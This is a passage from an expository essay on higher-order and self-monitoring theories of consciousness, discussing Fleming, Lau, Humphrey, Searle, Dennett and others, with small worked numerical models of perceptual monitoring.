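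The channels now show (2.5, 0.5). The probability of this activity under each hypothesis is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, where $r$ is its distance from the average for that hypothesis. The squared distances are 1 for scarlet, 5 for blue and 4 for no card, which gives 0.607, 0.082 and 0.135. "Present" gets the average of the two values for the cards, which is 0.344. Therefore

$$P(\text{present}\mid x)=\frac{0.5\times 0.344}{0.5\times 0.344+0.5\times 0.135}\approx 0.72.$$

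The system would report that it sees something. If it has to name a colour, the chance of scarlet is $0.607/(0.607+0.082)$, or about 0.88. The same calculation for two other inputs gives:

| Activity | Probability that a card is present | Probability of scarlet, given a card |
|---|---|---|
| (2.5, 0.5) | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| (0.5, 2.5) | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| (1.0, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.62 |

With the weak signal in the last row, the system reports seeing nothing but still favours scarlet when forced to guess. Blindsight patients behave similarly. The first two rows show the model's limit as an account of the character of experience, because the top level has the same value for scarlet as for blue. All the information about colour is in the middle level. Fleming accepts this division. He holds that inference about presence is necessary for awareness but may not be sufficient, and that the lower levels also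 contribute to what a person experiences.

The model also offers an explanation of *global ignition*, the widespread burst of brain activity that often accompanies reports of seeing something. Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many systems at once, and treats ignition as the broadcast. Fleming suggests that ignition reflects how much the brain's beliefs change, which he measures by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

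$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $q_i$ is the probability of each hypothesis before the input and $p_i$ its probability afterwards. For the input (2.5, 0.5), this comes to about 0.10 at the top level and 0.33 at the middle level. The middle level changes more because it has to settle which card is there as well as whether there is one. If the answer is "absent", there is nothing further to settle.

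When people correctly report that nothing was there, workspace theory predicts that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, stays inactive, because no stimulus has entered the workspace. Fleming's account predicts that it is active, because the top level of his model has to decide that nothing was there. He cites recordings from monkeys in which different groups of prefrontal neurons signalled "seen" and "unseen" with similar strength. This fits his model, but the monkeys had learned to report absence, so the activity might reflect the report rather than the awareness of seeing nothing.

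He also gives a thought experiment to show that the monitor needs information from outside the visual system. You are in a dark room, and someone tells you there may have been a faint flash. Your early visual areas have exactly the same activity whether your eyes are open or shut, but you can be sure that you didn't see a flash only if your eyes were shut. So the brain should take account of how much it can expect from its senses at that moment, and the position of the eyelids is good evidence of that.

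### Real, imagined or noise

In Lau's theory, the monitor also automatically sorts signals by their source, a process called *perceptual reality monitoring*. A visual signal may come from a card in view, from imagining a card, or from random activity in the visual system. *The mnemonic basis of subjective experience* (Lau, Michel, LeDoux and Fleming, 2022) explains the theory and combines it with the idea of a quality space.

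The monitor receives activity from sensory areas and has to compare it with the usual noise there. Suppose a group of neurons fires 6 spikes above its average. If the group normally varies by about 2 spikes, the signal is three standard deviations above average and probably isn't just noise. If it normally varies by 6, the same signal could easily be noise. The monitor also has to determine whether the signal started outside or inside the brain. On Lau's theory, how the monitor then classifies the signal determines whether the person has a conscious perception.

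The theory gives blindsight a simple explanation. The patient's visual signals are good enough to guide guesses, but the monitor does not classify them as reflecting the present world. The theory also explains why imagining a friend's face is not like seeing the friend. The image is available for reasoning and report, so Lau and his co-authors think it would feel like perception if global broadcast were enough. They also mention people with *aphantasia*, who lack vivid mental imagery but often do as well as others on tasks that seem to require it, such as rotating a shape in the mind.

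In dreams and hallucinations, the visual system produces signals without a stimulus, and the monitor wrongly classifies them as coming from the world. This could happen because the monitor is faulty, or because a working monitor receives abnormal input, for example from overactive sensory areas. Dreamers sometimes realise that they are dreaming, but the dream still looks real. On Lau's theory, their explicit judgment has changed while the automatic monitor keeps making the same mistake.

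One objection is that the visual system might not need a separate monitor to distinguish seeing from imagining, because signals from the eyes and signals from higher areas arrive in different layers of the visual cortex. Lau and his co-authors reply that dreams feel like perception even though no signal comes from the eyes. This challenges the objection but doesn't refute it, because spontaneous activity in a sleeping brain might start in the layers that normally receive signals from the eyes. Researchers would have to record from those layers during dreams to find out.

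They also cite recordings from monkeys in which largely separate groups of prefrontal neurons represented what the animal was seeing and what it was remembering. A monitor could use that difference to sort signals. But a prefrontal area could represent the two kinds of content separately without making either conscious, so these recordings show at most that the brain has the information such a monitor would need.

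Lau, Fleming, Michel and LeDoux admit that reality monitoring does not explain why a quality feels the way it does, even if it determines whether the quality is conscious.

### Remembering what scarlet is like

On the *higher-order mnemonic* view, people automatically remember how each experience compares with others. The view is called mnemonic because it makes memory part of even the simplest perception. When someone sees a scarlet card, her brain has already learned the layout of its own sensory codes, so it can locate the present response among them without her recalling crimson and blue cards one by one.

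The account starts from the sparse and smooth coding of the sensory cortex. A system that had learned the addresses of different stimuli in this code would have implicit information about how similar they are. The prefrontal and parietal areas, towards the front and the upper back of the brain, are plausible places for such a system. They already send signals to particular sensory neurons to direct attention or suppress distractions, which would be hard to do without some information about what those neurons represent. Computational models suggest that prefrontal circuits could store this information as pointers, as a computer program can store the address of some data instead of the data itself.

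The relevant memory is procedural, like a skill. A person can use it without being able to put it into words, which would explain why scarlet is so hard to describe. They build the map as their senses develop and revise it as they encounter new things. When the reality monitor accepts a signal, the brain interprets that signal by its place on the map, so the person always has some sense of what the experience is like.

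On this account, the brain tracks both reliability and location, but the account doesn't specify how the two fit together. One brain area might represent the location of scarlet while another tracks how far to trust the signal, or the representation of location might also encode the degree of confidence.

Explicit memory adds to more complex experiences. When someone walks into a restaurant, her knowledge of restaurants leads her to expect menus, tables and the smell of food. Her emotions draw on what she knows about herself and on signals from her body. Such memories may affect how the evening feels, but on this account the implicit map may be enough for seeing red.

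They also suggest a use for the map. Suppose you often order the chicken at your favourite restaurant, and then get food poisoning from chicken at home. You may lose interest in the restaurant, although nothing bad has happened to you there. Experiments with simple games indicate that people revise their expectations in this way by replaying earlier events, and that doing a demanding memory task at the same time interferes with this process. If the replay uses detailed sensory codes, the aversion could spread to other dishes, and more strongly to those that taste more similar. This is a reasonable guess about why a brain would keep a detailed map, but a brain could use the map to generalise without the replay feeling like anything.

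### A grid for smells

A brain that stored every similarity separately would need a lot of memory. The 93 colours that Kawakita and colleagues used form 4,278 pairs of different colours, but giving each colour three coordinates takes only 279 numbers. Lau and his co-authors suggest that the prefrontal cortex might save memory by using the kind of code that animals use to navigate.

When a rat crosses a room, each of its *grid cells* fires at a set of places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern. The combined activity of many grid cells indicates how far and in which direction the rat has moved. Researchers have found similar coding in humans, and for things other than physical space, such as abstract concepts and the frequency of a sound.

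The evidence closest to a quality space comes from smell. Experimenters mixed two odours in different proportions and gave each mixture a position on a flat map whose axes were the amounts of the two odours. Participants imagined moving across this map from one smell to another while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, showed the hexagonal pattern of a grid code. The brain seemed to represent the relations between smells as if they were distances between places.

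However, the participants had learned to navigate this map as part of the experiment. Lau, Fleming, Michel and LeDoux say it is unclear whether the brain uses such a code at other times. They suggest altering the relevant activity when people are not doing a navigation task and seeing whether their reports of experience change. The region in this study is also not the lateral prefrontal area that researchers associate with reality monitoring. The two regions are densely connected, so they might work together, but nobody has shown that they do when someone smells a rose.

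Even if the result were positive, the grid pattern alone would not explain how smells feel. Grid cells also represent where a rat is in a room, and nobody thinks that this gives each corner its own quality like scarlet or blue. If a grid code for smells helps to determine how they feel, it must do so because of what the code represents or how the brain uses it, neither of which the grid pattern explains.

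It is also unclear what it means for a percept to come with knowledge of its similarity to *all* others. The brain can't be actively comparing scarlet with every sound and smell it has ever registered. Most of this knowledge must lie unused in the connections between neurons, so Rosenthal's complaint that a mere disposition makes a person only potentially aware seems to apply here too. The best answer is that the brain actively represents scarlet's position among other percepts, and only the comparisons this makes possible are inactive. But then the feel of scarlet depends on a position whose relations to most other positions have no effect at the time.

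### Malach's local account

The neuroscientist Rafael Malach thinks the sensory areas don't need such help. On his view, the quality of an experience depends on how the pattern of activity in a sensory area differs from the patterns that other stimuli of the same category would produce there, and the connections between neighbouring neurons already capture these relations. In the four-neuron example, neurons 1 and 2 respond to both reds, so learning might link them strongly to each other and only weakly to neurons 3 and 4. The quality space would then be in the wiring of the visual cortex, and no higher area would have to learn it.

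A local theory has to explain why stimuli that people do not notice also activate the visual cortex. Malach answers that an experience occurs only when the activity crosses a threshold. Lau and his co-authors wonder why a threshold should matter, and suggest that strong activity allows a signal to reach other areas. They add that some people who lack the primary visual cortex still have some visual experience, so the crucial activity can't all be there. This second point is weaker, since Malach can locate the crucial activity in other visual areas.

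Their main reply is that even if the relations between experiences exist in the sensory cortex, this does not explain how people know so immediately what an experience is like. Higher areas can read out information from the senses, but this usually depends on the task and on attention, and often takes effort. Because grasping what scarlet is like takes no effort, they conclude that some higher mechanism must already have the relevant information.

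The reply assumes that experiencing scarlet includes knowing how it compares with other experiences. Malach could deny this and say that the look of scarlet consists in the local activity and its relations, and that the viewer needs further access only to compare or describe colours. Effortless access would then explain why people can easily *judge* what scarlet is like, but not why scarlet looks like anything. The two accounts predict different effects of damage to the higher map. If the damage changed how colours looked to a person but left her ability to discriminate them intact, that would be strong evidence against the local account. If it only made her slower or less accurate when describing colours, Malach's view would be more attractive.

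### How small a monitor could be

Most of these models are very small. The network that names digits and bets on its answers has 219 units, and anyone can work through Fleming's example with a pocket calculator. Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner based the *small-network argument* on this kind of observation. They argue that very small systems can meet the descriptions that theories of consciousness give. If meeting the description is enough for experience, then these systems have experiences, but hardly anyone believes that a network of 219 simulated units does.

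Other theories of consciousness face the same problem. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) note in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* that there are fairly trivial ways to satisfy every perspective on consciousness they consider. Adding a map doesn't help much, because a system made of the four invented neurons and a monitor that learned both the distances between their patterns and their usual level of noise would still be extremely simple.

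A theorist can respond by adding conditions. Cleeremans and colleagues require the system to learn about its representations by itself as it develops, and to care about what happens to it. They imagine a camera that keeps a record of the colours it has seen and comes to like some more than others. An ordinary camera has no experience of red, they say, partly because red does nothing to it. These conditions exclude the betting networks. But if these conditions distinguish systems that feel from those that don't, the second network explains less than it first seemed to. One could presumably also build a small network that meets a simple version of these conditions.

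Another response is that monitoring is only one of several things that experience requires. This fits Fleming's caution about sufficiency, and it answers the argument because a tiny network may lack the other things. But anyone who gives this response then has to say what those things are. Lau and his co-authors say that fruit flies have sparse and smooth codes for smell but probably lack the higher-order mechanisms, so they need not be conscious. This reasoning would not cover a fly to which evolution or an engineer had added a small monitor.

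The same difficulty affects attempts to assess artificial intelligence. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues include metacognition and quality spaces among their indicators of consciousness in AI. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, point out that this approach assumes *computational functionalism*, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness. In their illustrative model, the probability that current language models can be conscious ranges from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the theories favoured and the reading of the evidence. They warn against treating these figures as an established range. Shiller and colleagues combined several theories with expert judgments and found that the evidence was against consciousness in the language models of 2024, but not decisively. The evidence was much stronger against consciousness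 in ELIZA, a simple conversation program from the 1960s.

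## Sensation as the monitoring of one's own reactions

A monitor could also track how a person reacts, or is ready to react, to a stimulus. The scarlet card may draw her eyes, quicken her pulse slightly and bring the word "red" to mind. A brain that monitored these reactions would represent how the card affects her as well as what colour it is, and some theorists think that the feel of an experience comes from this monitoring.

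The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's *The Privatization of Sensation* (2000) gives a detailed account of this kind. It starts from a distinction that the philosopher Thomas Reid drew in the eighteenth century. Someone who smells a rose *perceives* that there is a rose nearby, and also has a *sensation* of sweetness at her nostrils. Humphrey thinks the brain handles the two separately. On his view, perception represents the outside world and has no feel of its own, while sensation represents what is happening at the body's surface and supplies the feel.

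He also suggests that sensation serves to mark what is happening here and now. Perception builds its model of the world from memory and rules as well as from the senses, so without sensation the model could stop matching the present. That might explain why people have sensations, but not why scarlet looks the way it does, since a sensation with the quality of green could have marked the present just as well.

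### From a wriggle to a sensation

Natural selection can shape a trait only if the trait affects survival, and the private quality of a sensation doesn't seem to affect anything. Humphrey's solution is that sensing began as public behaviour and became private only after evolution had shaped it.

He asks the reader to picture an amoeba-like animal in an ancient sea. It wriggles one way when salt touches its skin and another way when red light falls on it. Selection favours the wriggle that best suits each stimulus. At this stage the animal only reacts, and there is no reason to think it is aware of anything.

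As the animal's life becomes more complicated, it would benefit from a record of what is happening to it. The commands that produce its wriggles already contain the information it needs, because they depend on where the stimulus is, what kind it is and what to do about it. So the animal monitors its own commands instead of analysing the signals from its skin again. It senses salt at a particular spot by registering that it is ordering a salt-wriggle there.

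Eventually wriggling at the point of contact stops being useful. The animal cannot give up the commands, because it now relies on them to know what is happening to it. Instead, the commands stop reaching the skin. Over many generations they travel less and less far out along the incoming sensory nerve, until the whole process is a loop inside the brain. Humphrey calls this change *privatization*. In later work he calls the evaluative response itself *sentition*, whether it occurs at the skin or only inside the brain.

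Humphrey describes this as a cartoon of evolution, not an accurate history. It still usefully illustrates how a brain can get a summary of a stimulus with little effort by reading its own orders. But the summary includes only what made a difference to the orders. If the animal wriggled in the same way for salt and for a harmless mineral, it could not tell them apart by monitoring its wriggles, however differently the two affected its skin.

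### How a reaction could have a quality

Humphrey thinks that a sensation is something a person does, not something she has, as people usually put it. Someone with a sore toe is "paining", and someone looking at the scarlet card is responding "redly" to the light reaching her eyes. The quality of the sensation is the style of the response. In his view, red feels as it does because our distant ancestors responded to red light in a particular way, and the internal version of that response has kept the old form.

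Humphrey compares this to a clock. The shadow on a sundial in the northern hemisphere moves in the direction we now call clockwise. Makers of mechanical clocks could have made the hands go the other way, but people were used to the old direction. Either direction would tell the time equally well, so the reason modern clocks run clockwise is historical. Similarly, he accepts that a sensation of some other quality could now do the job of the sensation of red. Once the response had become private, selection no longer constrained its form, which may have drifted a little.

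Humphrey can therefore accept Locke's point that swapping colour qualities might make no practical difference today, while still giving a biological reason for the qualities we have. Rosenthal cannot accept Locke's point, because he defines a quality by what it allows someone to tell apart. Humphrey can also explain why the senses differ, whereas Rosenthal's map leaves them unconnected. On Humphrey's account, responding to a sound and responding to a light are different kinds of activity, whether or not a chain of stimuli connects them.

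The clock analogy helps less with the character question than it first seems to. We can see which way a clock's hands move, and the sundial explains why they move that way. The history of sensations could at most explain why the response to red has a certain form, but we would still need to know why a response of that form looks like *this*. Nobody knows what wriggle red light once prompted, so the theory also does not predict which reactions lie behind which colours.

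### Feedback and the ipsundrum

When the commands turn back inside the brain, they can alter the incoming signal that caused them. The altered signal prompts a new command, which alters the signal again. Humphrey thinks this feedback keeps a sensation going longer than the stimulus alone would, and gives it what he calls a "thick" present moment.

A simple loop shows why the feedback has to be well adjusted. Suppose each trip round it multiplies the activity by $g$, so that after $n$ trips the activity is

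$$a_n = g^n a_0.$$

If the activity starts at 8 and $g$ is 0.5, only 0.25 remains after five trips. If $g$ is 1.1, the activity reaches about 54 after twenty trips and keeps growing. It stays at 8 only if $g$ is exactly 1, which is why Humphrey says the loop's output has to match its input precisely. Because real neurons can only fire so fast, the loop can partly adjust itself. If it amplifies moderate activity but levels off when activity is high, it will settle at a steady level. A state that a system settles into is called an *attractor*.

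Humphrey calls the attractor behind a sensation the *ipsundrum*. It is a complicated pattern of activity that the loop repeats, and the subject reads this pattern when she introspects. According to *Only mammals and birds are sentient*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of his 2023 book *Sentience*, having an ipsundrum is all or nothing. Humphrey holds that only mammals and birds have one.

The summary expresses uncertainty about why this pattern in particular should feel like something, and raises the question of how anyone could distinguish an ipsundrum from an accidental feedback loop. This is a serious gap because brains are full of feedback. Humphrey offers some behavioural signs of sensation. He expects animals with sensations to play with them, and thinks an animal that seeks out sensations for their own sake almost certainly has them. Readers of the summary pointed to octopuses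 that seem to play and to a study of bumblebees rolling balls. Humphrey thinks there are more mundane explanations for the octopuses' behaviour, and a learning system might seek novelty simply because exploring is useful.

### Helen and H.D.

Much of Humphrey's evidence concerns vision that seems to have lost its feel. He worked for years with Helen, a monkey whose primary visual cortex had been surgically removed. At first she was listless and seemed blind, but after her keepers began to let her explore outdoors, she learned to avoid obstacles and find food by sight. Humphrey says in *In Reply*, his answer to commentators on his theory, that anyone who watched her moving about would have thought her vision almost normal.

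But she seemed not to know that she was seeing. After Humphrey trained her to reach for a flashing light on the end of a stick, she immediately reached for a clicking loudspeaker as well, and he had difficulty teaching her to respond only to the light. If the light and the loudspeaker were close together, she sometimes reached between them. Humphrey concludes that she perceived where things were without any visual sensation by which she could tell which sense she was using.

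The reaching has a simpler explanation. Helen had learned that touching something on the end of a stick brought a reward, and an animal might well try the same thing with a new signal even if a flash and a click felt quite different to it. Her skill at finding her way about doesn't show that she lacked visual experience either. Overgaard and colleagues suggested that GR had a poor kind of conscious vision, and Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, takes this view of blindsight in general. If that is right, Helen, who could not be asked what she experienced, might have had such vision too.

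The other case is H.D., a woman who could describe her experience. She lost her sight at three when her corneas became scarred, and had an operation to restore them at 27. Afterwards she could point to objects and avoid obstacles, but she insisted that she was still blind. *Phenomenal Consciousness as an Evolutionary Invention* (Marcinčinová, 2024) reports Humphrey's interpretation that the operation restored H.D.'s perception but not her sensation. She became depressed, and he thinks this was because her new sight lacked what mattered most to her.

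In his later books, Humphrey gives sensation a larger purpose than marking the present. He thinks it makes creatures enjoy existing and want to go on existing. H.D.'s depression fits this, but it would also be an ordinary reaction to an operation that gave her much less sight than promised. After 24 years without seeing, she may also have found it hard to recognise a faint or disorderly visual experience as seeing.

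If sensation and perception are fully separate, there should also be people who have lost perception but kept sensation. Humphrey cites patients with colour agnosia, who still experience a colourful visual field but can no longer judge what colour a particular object is. However, these patients may have trouble naming or judging colours rather than perceiving them.

Even if he is right about all of these patients, their cases would show that perception can occur without sensation, but not that sensation is the monitoring of a reaction. To test that, one would need somebody who had lost the internal commands but kept the incoming visual signals, or the reverse. Helen's case is slightly awkward for the theory, because the midbrain pathway that guided her is old, and one might have expected the remains of an ancient reaction to survive there. Humphrey can answer that privatization moved the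 reaction into newer parts of the brain, but we can't tell from Helen's behaviour whether it did.

### Searle's criticisms

In a 2006 review of Humphrey's book *Seeing Red* in The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle objected that a few cases of unconscious perception cannot show that all perception is unconscious, especially since blindsight patients get so little information from it. Nobody expects a person without any primary visual cortex to drive across a country or read a book. Searle's objection is right about the argument from blindsight. Humphrey could point to Helen as an exception, though finding one's way round a field is still much simpler than reading.

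Searle also denies that all consciousness is sensation. A person can lie awake in a dark room, feeling little more than the weight of the blankets, and be fully conscious of a philosophical problem. Humphrey anticipated this objection in earlier work, where he claimed that people "hear" their thoughts as a kind of inner voice, and that without this sensory element the thoughts would no longer be conscious. That may be true of thinking in words, but it is less convincing when someone sees that an argument fails before she has put the reason into words.

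At a conference some years before the review, Searle had challenged Humphrey with the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to switch between two orientations. The image at the eye stays the same, so the visual sensation should too, yet something in the experience plainly changes. Humphrey admitted this, and replied that the viewer may form an unconscious plan to take hold of the cube. He said that this plan changes when the cube switches, and that planning an action has a slight feel, which he calls an *agentic* quality. This ingenious answer extends the idea of monitoring one's reactions from sensation to intended action. But the switch looks like a change in the cube's depth on the page rather than a change in how one's hand feels.

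In the review, Searle objects to calling the sensation of red an action because we can choose whether to wave but not whether to see red. This objection misses Humphrey's theory, which requires only that the brain send a command. When something flies at our eyes, the brain commands the eyelids to blink even though we don't choose to.

Humphrey wants to show that a sensation is identical with something the brain does. To make this easier, he lists features that sensations share with bodily actions, such as belonging to somebody, having a place in the body and happening in the present. Searle's main objection is that Humphrey tacitly includes the feel on the mental side, while on the brain's side there are only commands and feedback loops, and nothing about them implies that they feel like anything. He thinks that science should look for how the brain *causes* experience and give up the search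 for an identity.

Humphrey had already answered a similar objection from Robert Van Gulick, who imagined a robot that responds to stimuli and monitors its responses but feels nothing. Humphrey says he is a functionalist, and he thinks that once a theory has accounted for everything that distinguishes someone who has a red sensation, nothing is left to explain. He adds that the robot would be very hard to build in the right way, since the pathways have such a long evolutionary history. The difficulty of building it doesn't help him much, because a functionalist who grants that it could be built still has to say whether it would feel anything. The functionalist answer works only if the account is complete, and Humphrey admits that it isn't, since he has not yet explained in technical terms what makes a subject the *author* of a response.

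### From illusion to "surrealism"

If sensations are responses that the subject reads, she might misread them. Humphrey's 2006 and 2011 books came close to illusionism, the view that experiences only seem to have the special qualities that resist physical explanation. He compared the ipsundrum to a stage trick, a physical arrangement that gives a false impression of magic.

He later changed his mind about the word "illusion". In *Redder than Red* (2016), he argues that sensations represent how a person feels about a stimulus, and that they don't misrepresent anything because she really feels that way. If anything, they present her relation to the stimulus as "super-real". He calls this position *phenomenal surrealism*, and in later work he describes phenomenal consciousness as an invention of evolution.

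Humphrey (2016), in *A Riddle Written on the Brain*, compares having a sensation to finding a cartoon funny. The brain responds evaluatively to sensory signals, and the mind then reads this response and represents it as redness, much as a person's amusement at a cartoon appears to her as the cartoon's funniness. People who find a cartoon funny would be mistaken only if they thought the ink had some property of funniness that a chemist could look for.

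The change of name may matter less than it seems. Keith Frankish, who gave illusionism its name, replied that Humphrey was defending the reality of our relation to stimuli, not of the feels themselves. Marcinčinová agrees that the two positions are compatible, noting that for Frankish, too, an "illusion" of this sort can carry useful information and need not be a blunder. Frankish has also proposed that introspection monitors the patterns of reaction that experiences evoke, which is close to Humphrey's view of what is monitored.

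### Predicting one's own reactions

In Humphrey's account, a person reacts to something, and her mind then monitors the reaction. Daniel Dennett's account of qualities doesn't need this second stage. He holds that the quality scarlet has for someone is nothing more than the sum of her dispositions to react to it, such as her inclinations to notice it in a crowd, call it red, and be reminded of a particular coat.

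Dennett's view has an odd consequence for tastes that change. A woman who hated coffee as a child now drinks it every morning. Her reactions to it are quite different, so on Dennett's view coffee must have a different quality for her. She might insist that it tastes the same as it always did and that she has simply come to like it. But it is hard to see how she could be sure, because she has to compare today's coffee with a memory that may have changed along with her liking. This uncertainty helps Dennett's view but doesn't prove it, since there may be a fact about her childhood experience that she can no longer check.

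If people only have dispositions, it is puzzling that redness seems to be a property of a tomato. Dennett later proposed that the brain predicts its own reactions and projects them onto the object. A slice of cake looks delicious because the brain expects to want it and treats this expectation as a fact about the cake. A cartoon seems funny in itself for the same reason. Knowing how one will react to something is useful, and it is simplest to keep that knowledge with everything else one knows about the thing.

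Andy Clark, Karl Friston and Sam Wilkinson have taken this idea in a Bayesian direction. An invented example shows how a prediction and a reaction could combine. Suppose a brain has learned to expect a pull of strength $m$ from cake, with variance $\sigma_m^2$, and signals from the body now indicate a pull of $s$, with variance $\sigma_s^2$. If the errors follow normal curves, the best estimate of the pull is

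$$\hat r = \frac{m/\sigma_m^2 + s/\sigma_s^2}{1/\sigma_m^2 + 1/\sigma_s^2}.$$

If the expected pull is 6 with a variance of 1, and the signal is 8 with a variance of 4, the estimate is $(6+2)/1.25$, or 6.4. The expectation counts for more because the signal is less reliable. If the body had not yet reacted to the cake at all, so that $s$ was 0, the estimate would still be 4.8, and the cake would look fairly delicious.

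On this account, the monitor predicts a reaction and the reaction then corrects the prediction, whereas Humphrey's monitor registers a reaction after it happens. That would help to explain why seeing a colour feels immediate, and why the quality seems to lie in the object. Van Gulick had objected that when he looks at a red Coke can, the red seems to belong to the can and not to anything happening at his eyes. Humphrey had to reply that if Van Gulick walked up to the can until it became a blur, he would notice that the sensation had changed and the can had not. A theorist who accepts projection can simply agree with Van Gulick about how the red seems.

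The formula applies equally well to many things that have no feel, such as a thermostat's estimate of how much a heater will warm a room. Projection may explain why people attribute a quality to the tomato, but only if something else explains why predicting a reaction produces a quality at all.

### Movement and control

Humphrey's example of the Coke can suggests another way to connect experience with action. As a viewer walks towards the can, its image grows. If she presses on her eyeball, the scene shifts, and if she puts on dark glasses, the colours change. Humphrey takes these facts to show that visual sensations represent what is happening at the eyes. On the *sensorimotor* view, whose best-known defenders are Kevin O'Regan and Alva Noë, they matter because the feel of seeing lies in how the input depends on the viewer's movements, and in her practical grasp of that dependence.

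Humphrey's theory is easy to confuse with the sensorimotor theory because both concern action. Humphrey thinks the brain monitors a response to the stimulus, such as an internal one that evolved from a wriggle, while sensorimotor theorists are interested in what would happen to the stimulus if the person moved. A sponge's softness, for example, is the way it gives under someone's fingers when she squeezes it, which no single moment of pressure on the skin contains. The sensorimotor view suits touch very well. It also offers a natural account of how the senses differ, since closing one's eyes changes what one sees but not what one hears.

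Clark made a related suggestion in his commentary on Humphrey, that a perceiver might have direct access to features of the act of detecting something, and so judge that seeing differs from hearing without needing a separate sensation. Humphrey replied that perception cannot reveal which sense it comes from in this way, because Helen confused lights with sounds.

He also appealed to Bach-y-Rita's device for seeing by touch, which turns a camera's image into a coarse pattern on the wearer's back. When the wearer controls the camera, her input depends on her movements somewhat as it does in vision, so on a sensorimotor account her experience should become more like seeing. Humphrey says that it remains firmly tactile. This is a problem for the sensorimotor account, but perhaps not a decisive one, because the device only roughly copies the way input depends on movement in ordinary vision, and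 the pattern on the back does not change with each eye movement.

Colour is harder to explain than softness. A scarlet card and a blue card reflect light differently as the viewer tilts them or carries them to the window, and these patterns of change could distinguish the two colours. But she still sees a colour that is flashed too briefly for her to move. The sensorimotor theorist can reply that she knows how the input *would* have changed. This makes the feel depend on knowledge she isn't using, so Rosenthal's complaint about dispositions applies.

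### Pain, and two shades of red

Pain fits reaction-based accounts better than colour does. Wanting to pull away from a burn and make it stop seems to be part of its hurting, so a monitor that registered this urge would register part of the pain itself. It is much harder to imagine someone who screams and pulls away from a hot stove while feeling only pleasure than someone whose experiences of red and green are swapped but who behaves as we do. Reaction-based accounts can explain why, since on these accounts the urge to get away is part of how pain feels.

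This account doesn't explain everything about pain. A burn and a pinprick on the same finger may both make someone snatch her hand away, but they feel quite different. The difficulty is much greater with colours. Most people react to scarlet and crimson in the same way for almost every practical purpose, yet they can see the difference at a glance. If the monitor registers only "stop and look", the two reds occupy the same point on the map of reactions and should look identical.

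Humphrey could reply that the ancestral reaction came in degrees. Suppose coloured light makes an animal contract two parts of its body, with strengths of 7 and 3 for scarlet, 6 and 4 for crimson, and 1 and 9 for blue. The distance between the reactions is about 1.4 for the two reds, 8.5 for scarlet and blue, and 7.1 for crimson and blue, so the reds are close together and far from blue, as they are in experience. Selection would not have had to favour a separate reaction to each shade, because a reaction that varied smoothly with the light would also have differed slightly between similar shades. But then those small differences had no use of their own, and Humphrey's appeal to survival explains only the broad layout of colour experience. We also have no evidence that any ancient animal's reactions were fine enough to distinguish all the shades that people can.

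Dennett has a quicker answer. Someone who can tell scarlet from crimson is disposed to say "different" when she sees them together, and that is a difference in her reactions. In this sense, no two distinguishable shades prompt the same reactions. But she says "different" because her visual system has already distinguished the shades. If the list of reactions includes every such judgment, the map of reactions will match the map of discriminations only because it copies it. A defender of the sensory map could then say that the visual system's earlier responses determine how the two reds differ, and that monitoring the reactions to them adds only how much each red attracts, alarms or pleases the viewer.

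## What is felt when the monitor and the response disagree

A monitor can make mistakes, whether it registers activity in the visual system or the person's reactions to that activity. Suppose someone looks at the scarlet card and her visual system produces its usual pattern, (8, 4, 0, 0), but her monitor registers a response at the place on the map for blue. She might feel scarlet, blue, or nothing, and each possibility poses a problem for the theory.

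A monitor that worked tolerably well would rarely make a mistake this large, but it should often make small ones. Suppose it reads each of the four neurons with an independent error of standard deviation 2, then picks the card whose pattern is nearest. It will mistake scarlet for crimson on about 24 per cent of looks, and for blue on fewer than one in a thousand. So a theorist who posits a separate monitor has to say what is felt when the monitor and the response disagree in everyday vision, as well as in thought experiments.

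### Scarlet, blue or nothing

If she feels scarlet, her experience matches the response despite the monitor's mistake. The higher-order representation then looks irrelevant to what the experience is like. Philosophers including Karen Neander, Katalin Balog and Joseph Levine have pressed this difficulty, and Lau and Brown spell it out in *The Emperor's New Phenomenology*. A defender could retreat to the view that monitoring only determines whether a response is felt, not how it feels. But then the monitor would not have to register where a response lies on the map, and a signal that carried no information about colour would work equally well.

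If she experiences blue, the monitor determines what her experience is like, as the self-monitoring account requires, but the scarlet pattern contributes nothing to it. Rosenthal accepts this. Oddly, though, because her visual system still guides much of what she does, she might correctly match the card to a scarlet thread while insisting that the card looks blue.

The philosopher Scott Sturgeon used a similar case against inner sense. If someone's visual system represented red while her inner sense registered orange, she should be inclined to judge both that the card is red and that it seems orange, without inferring either. Nobody appears to be in this position, but that is only weak evidence against a separate monitor. Large errors may be very rare, and someone whose monitor confused scarlet with crimson would call the card red either way. Sturgeon's case also conflicts with a strong intuition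 that anyone who thinks she is having a certain experience is having it. A theorist can keep that intuition by saying that the experience matches what the monitor registers, but then the experience depends on the monitor alone.

If she feels nothing, then monitoring produces a feel only when it is accurate, so both the response and the monitor remain part of the explanation. But she will sincerely say that the card looks blue, and the theorist has to tell her that it does not look any way to her.

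The choice does not arise in theories where the monitor merely quotes or points to the perception, but only because such a monitor registers nothing about the colour or what it resembles.

### A monitor with nothing to register

Suppose the four neurons are silent and the monitor registers the scarlet pattern anyway. This is a *targetless higher-order state*, a representation of a first-order state that does not exist. In an ordinary hallucination of a scarlet card, there is no card, but the visual system still responds as it would to a real one. Here there is no visual response either, yet it seems to the person that she is seeing scarlet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the objection from such states to Byrne, Neander and Levine, who ask whether she experiences scarlet.

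A person's monitor might represent a visual state that she is not in. If she still has the visual experience, someone could have rich visual experience with no visual states at all. If she doesn't, the monitor's activity is not enough for experience, and a person can be wrong about whether she is experiencing anything. This problem arises for inner-sense theories and for Rosenthal's theory because they treat the monitor and the response as separate states. It does not arise for Carruthers's dispositional theory, because the higher-order content belongs to the perception itself and cannot occur without it.

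Lycan and Rosenthal both answered that the person does have the experience. For Rosenthal, consciousness is how a person's mind appears to her, and appearances can be wrong. Berger and Brown add that we should expect targetless thoughts on this view, because there is no good reason to think that the mind, unlike other things, must be as it seems.

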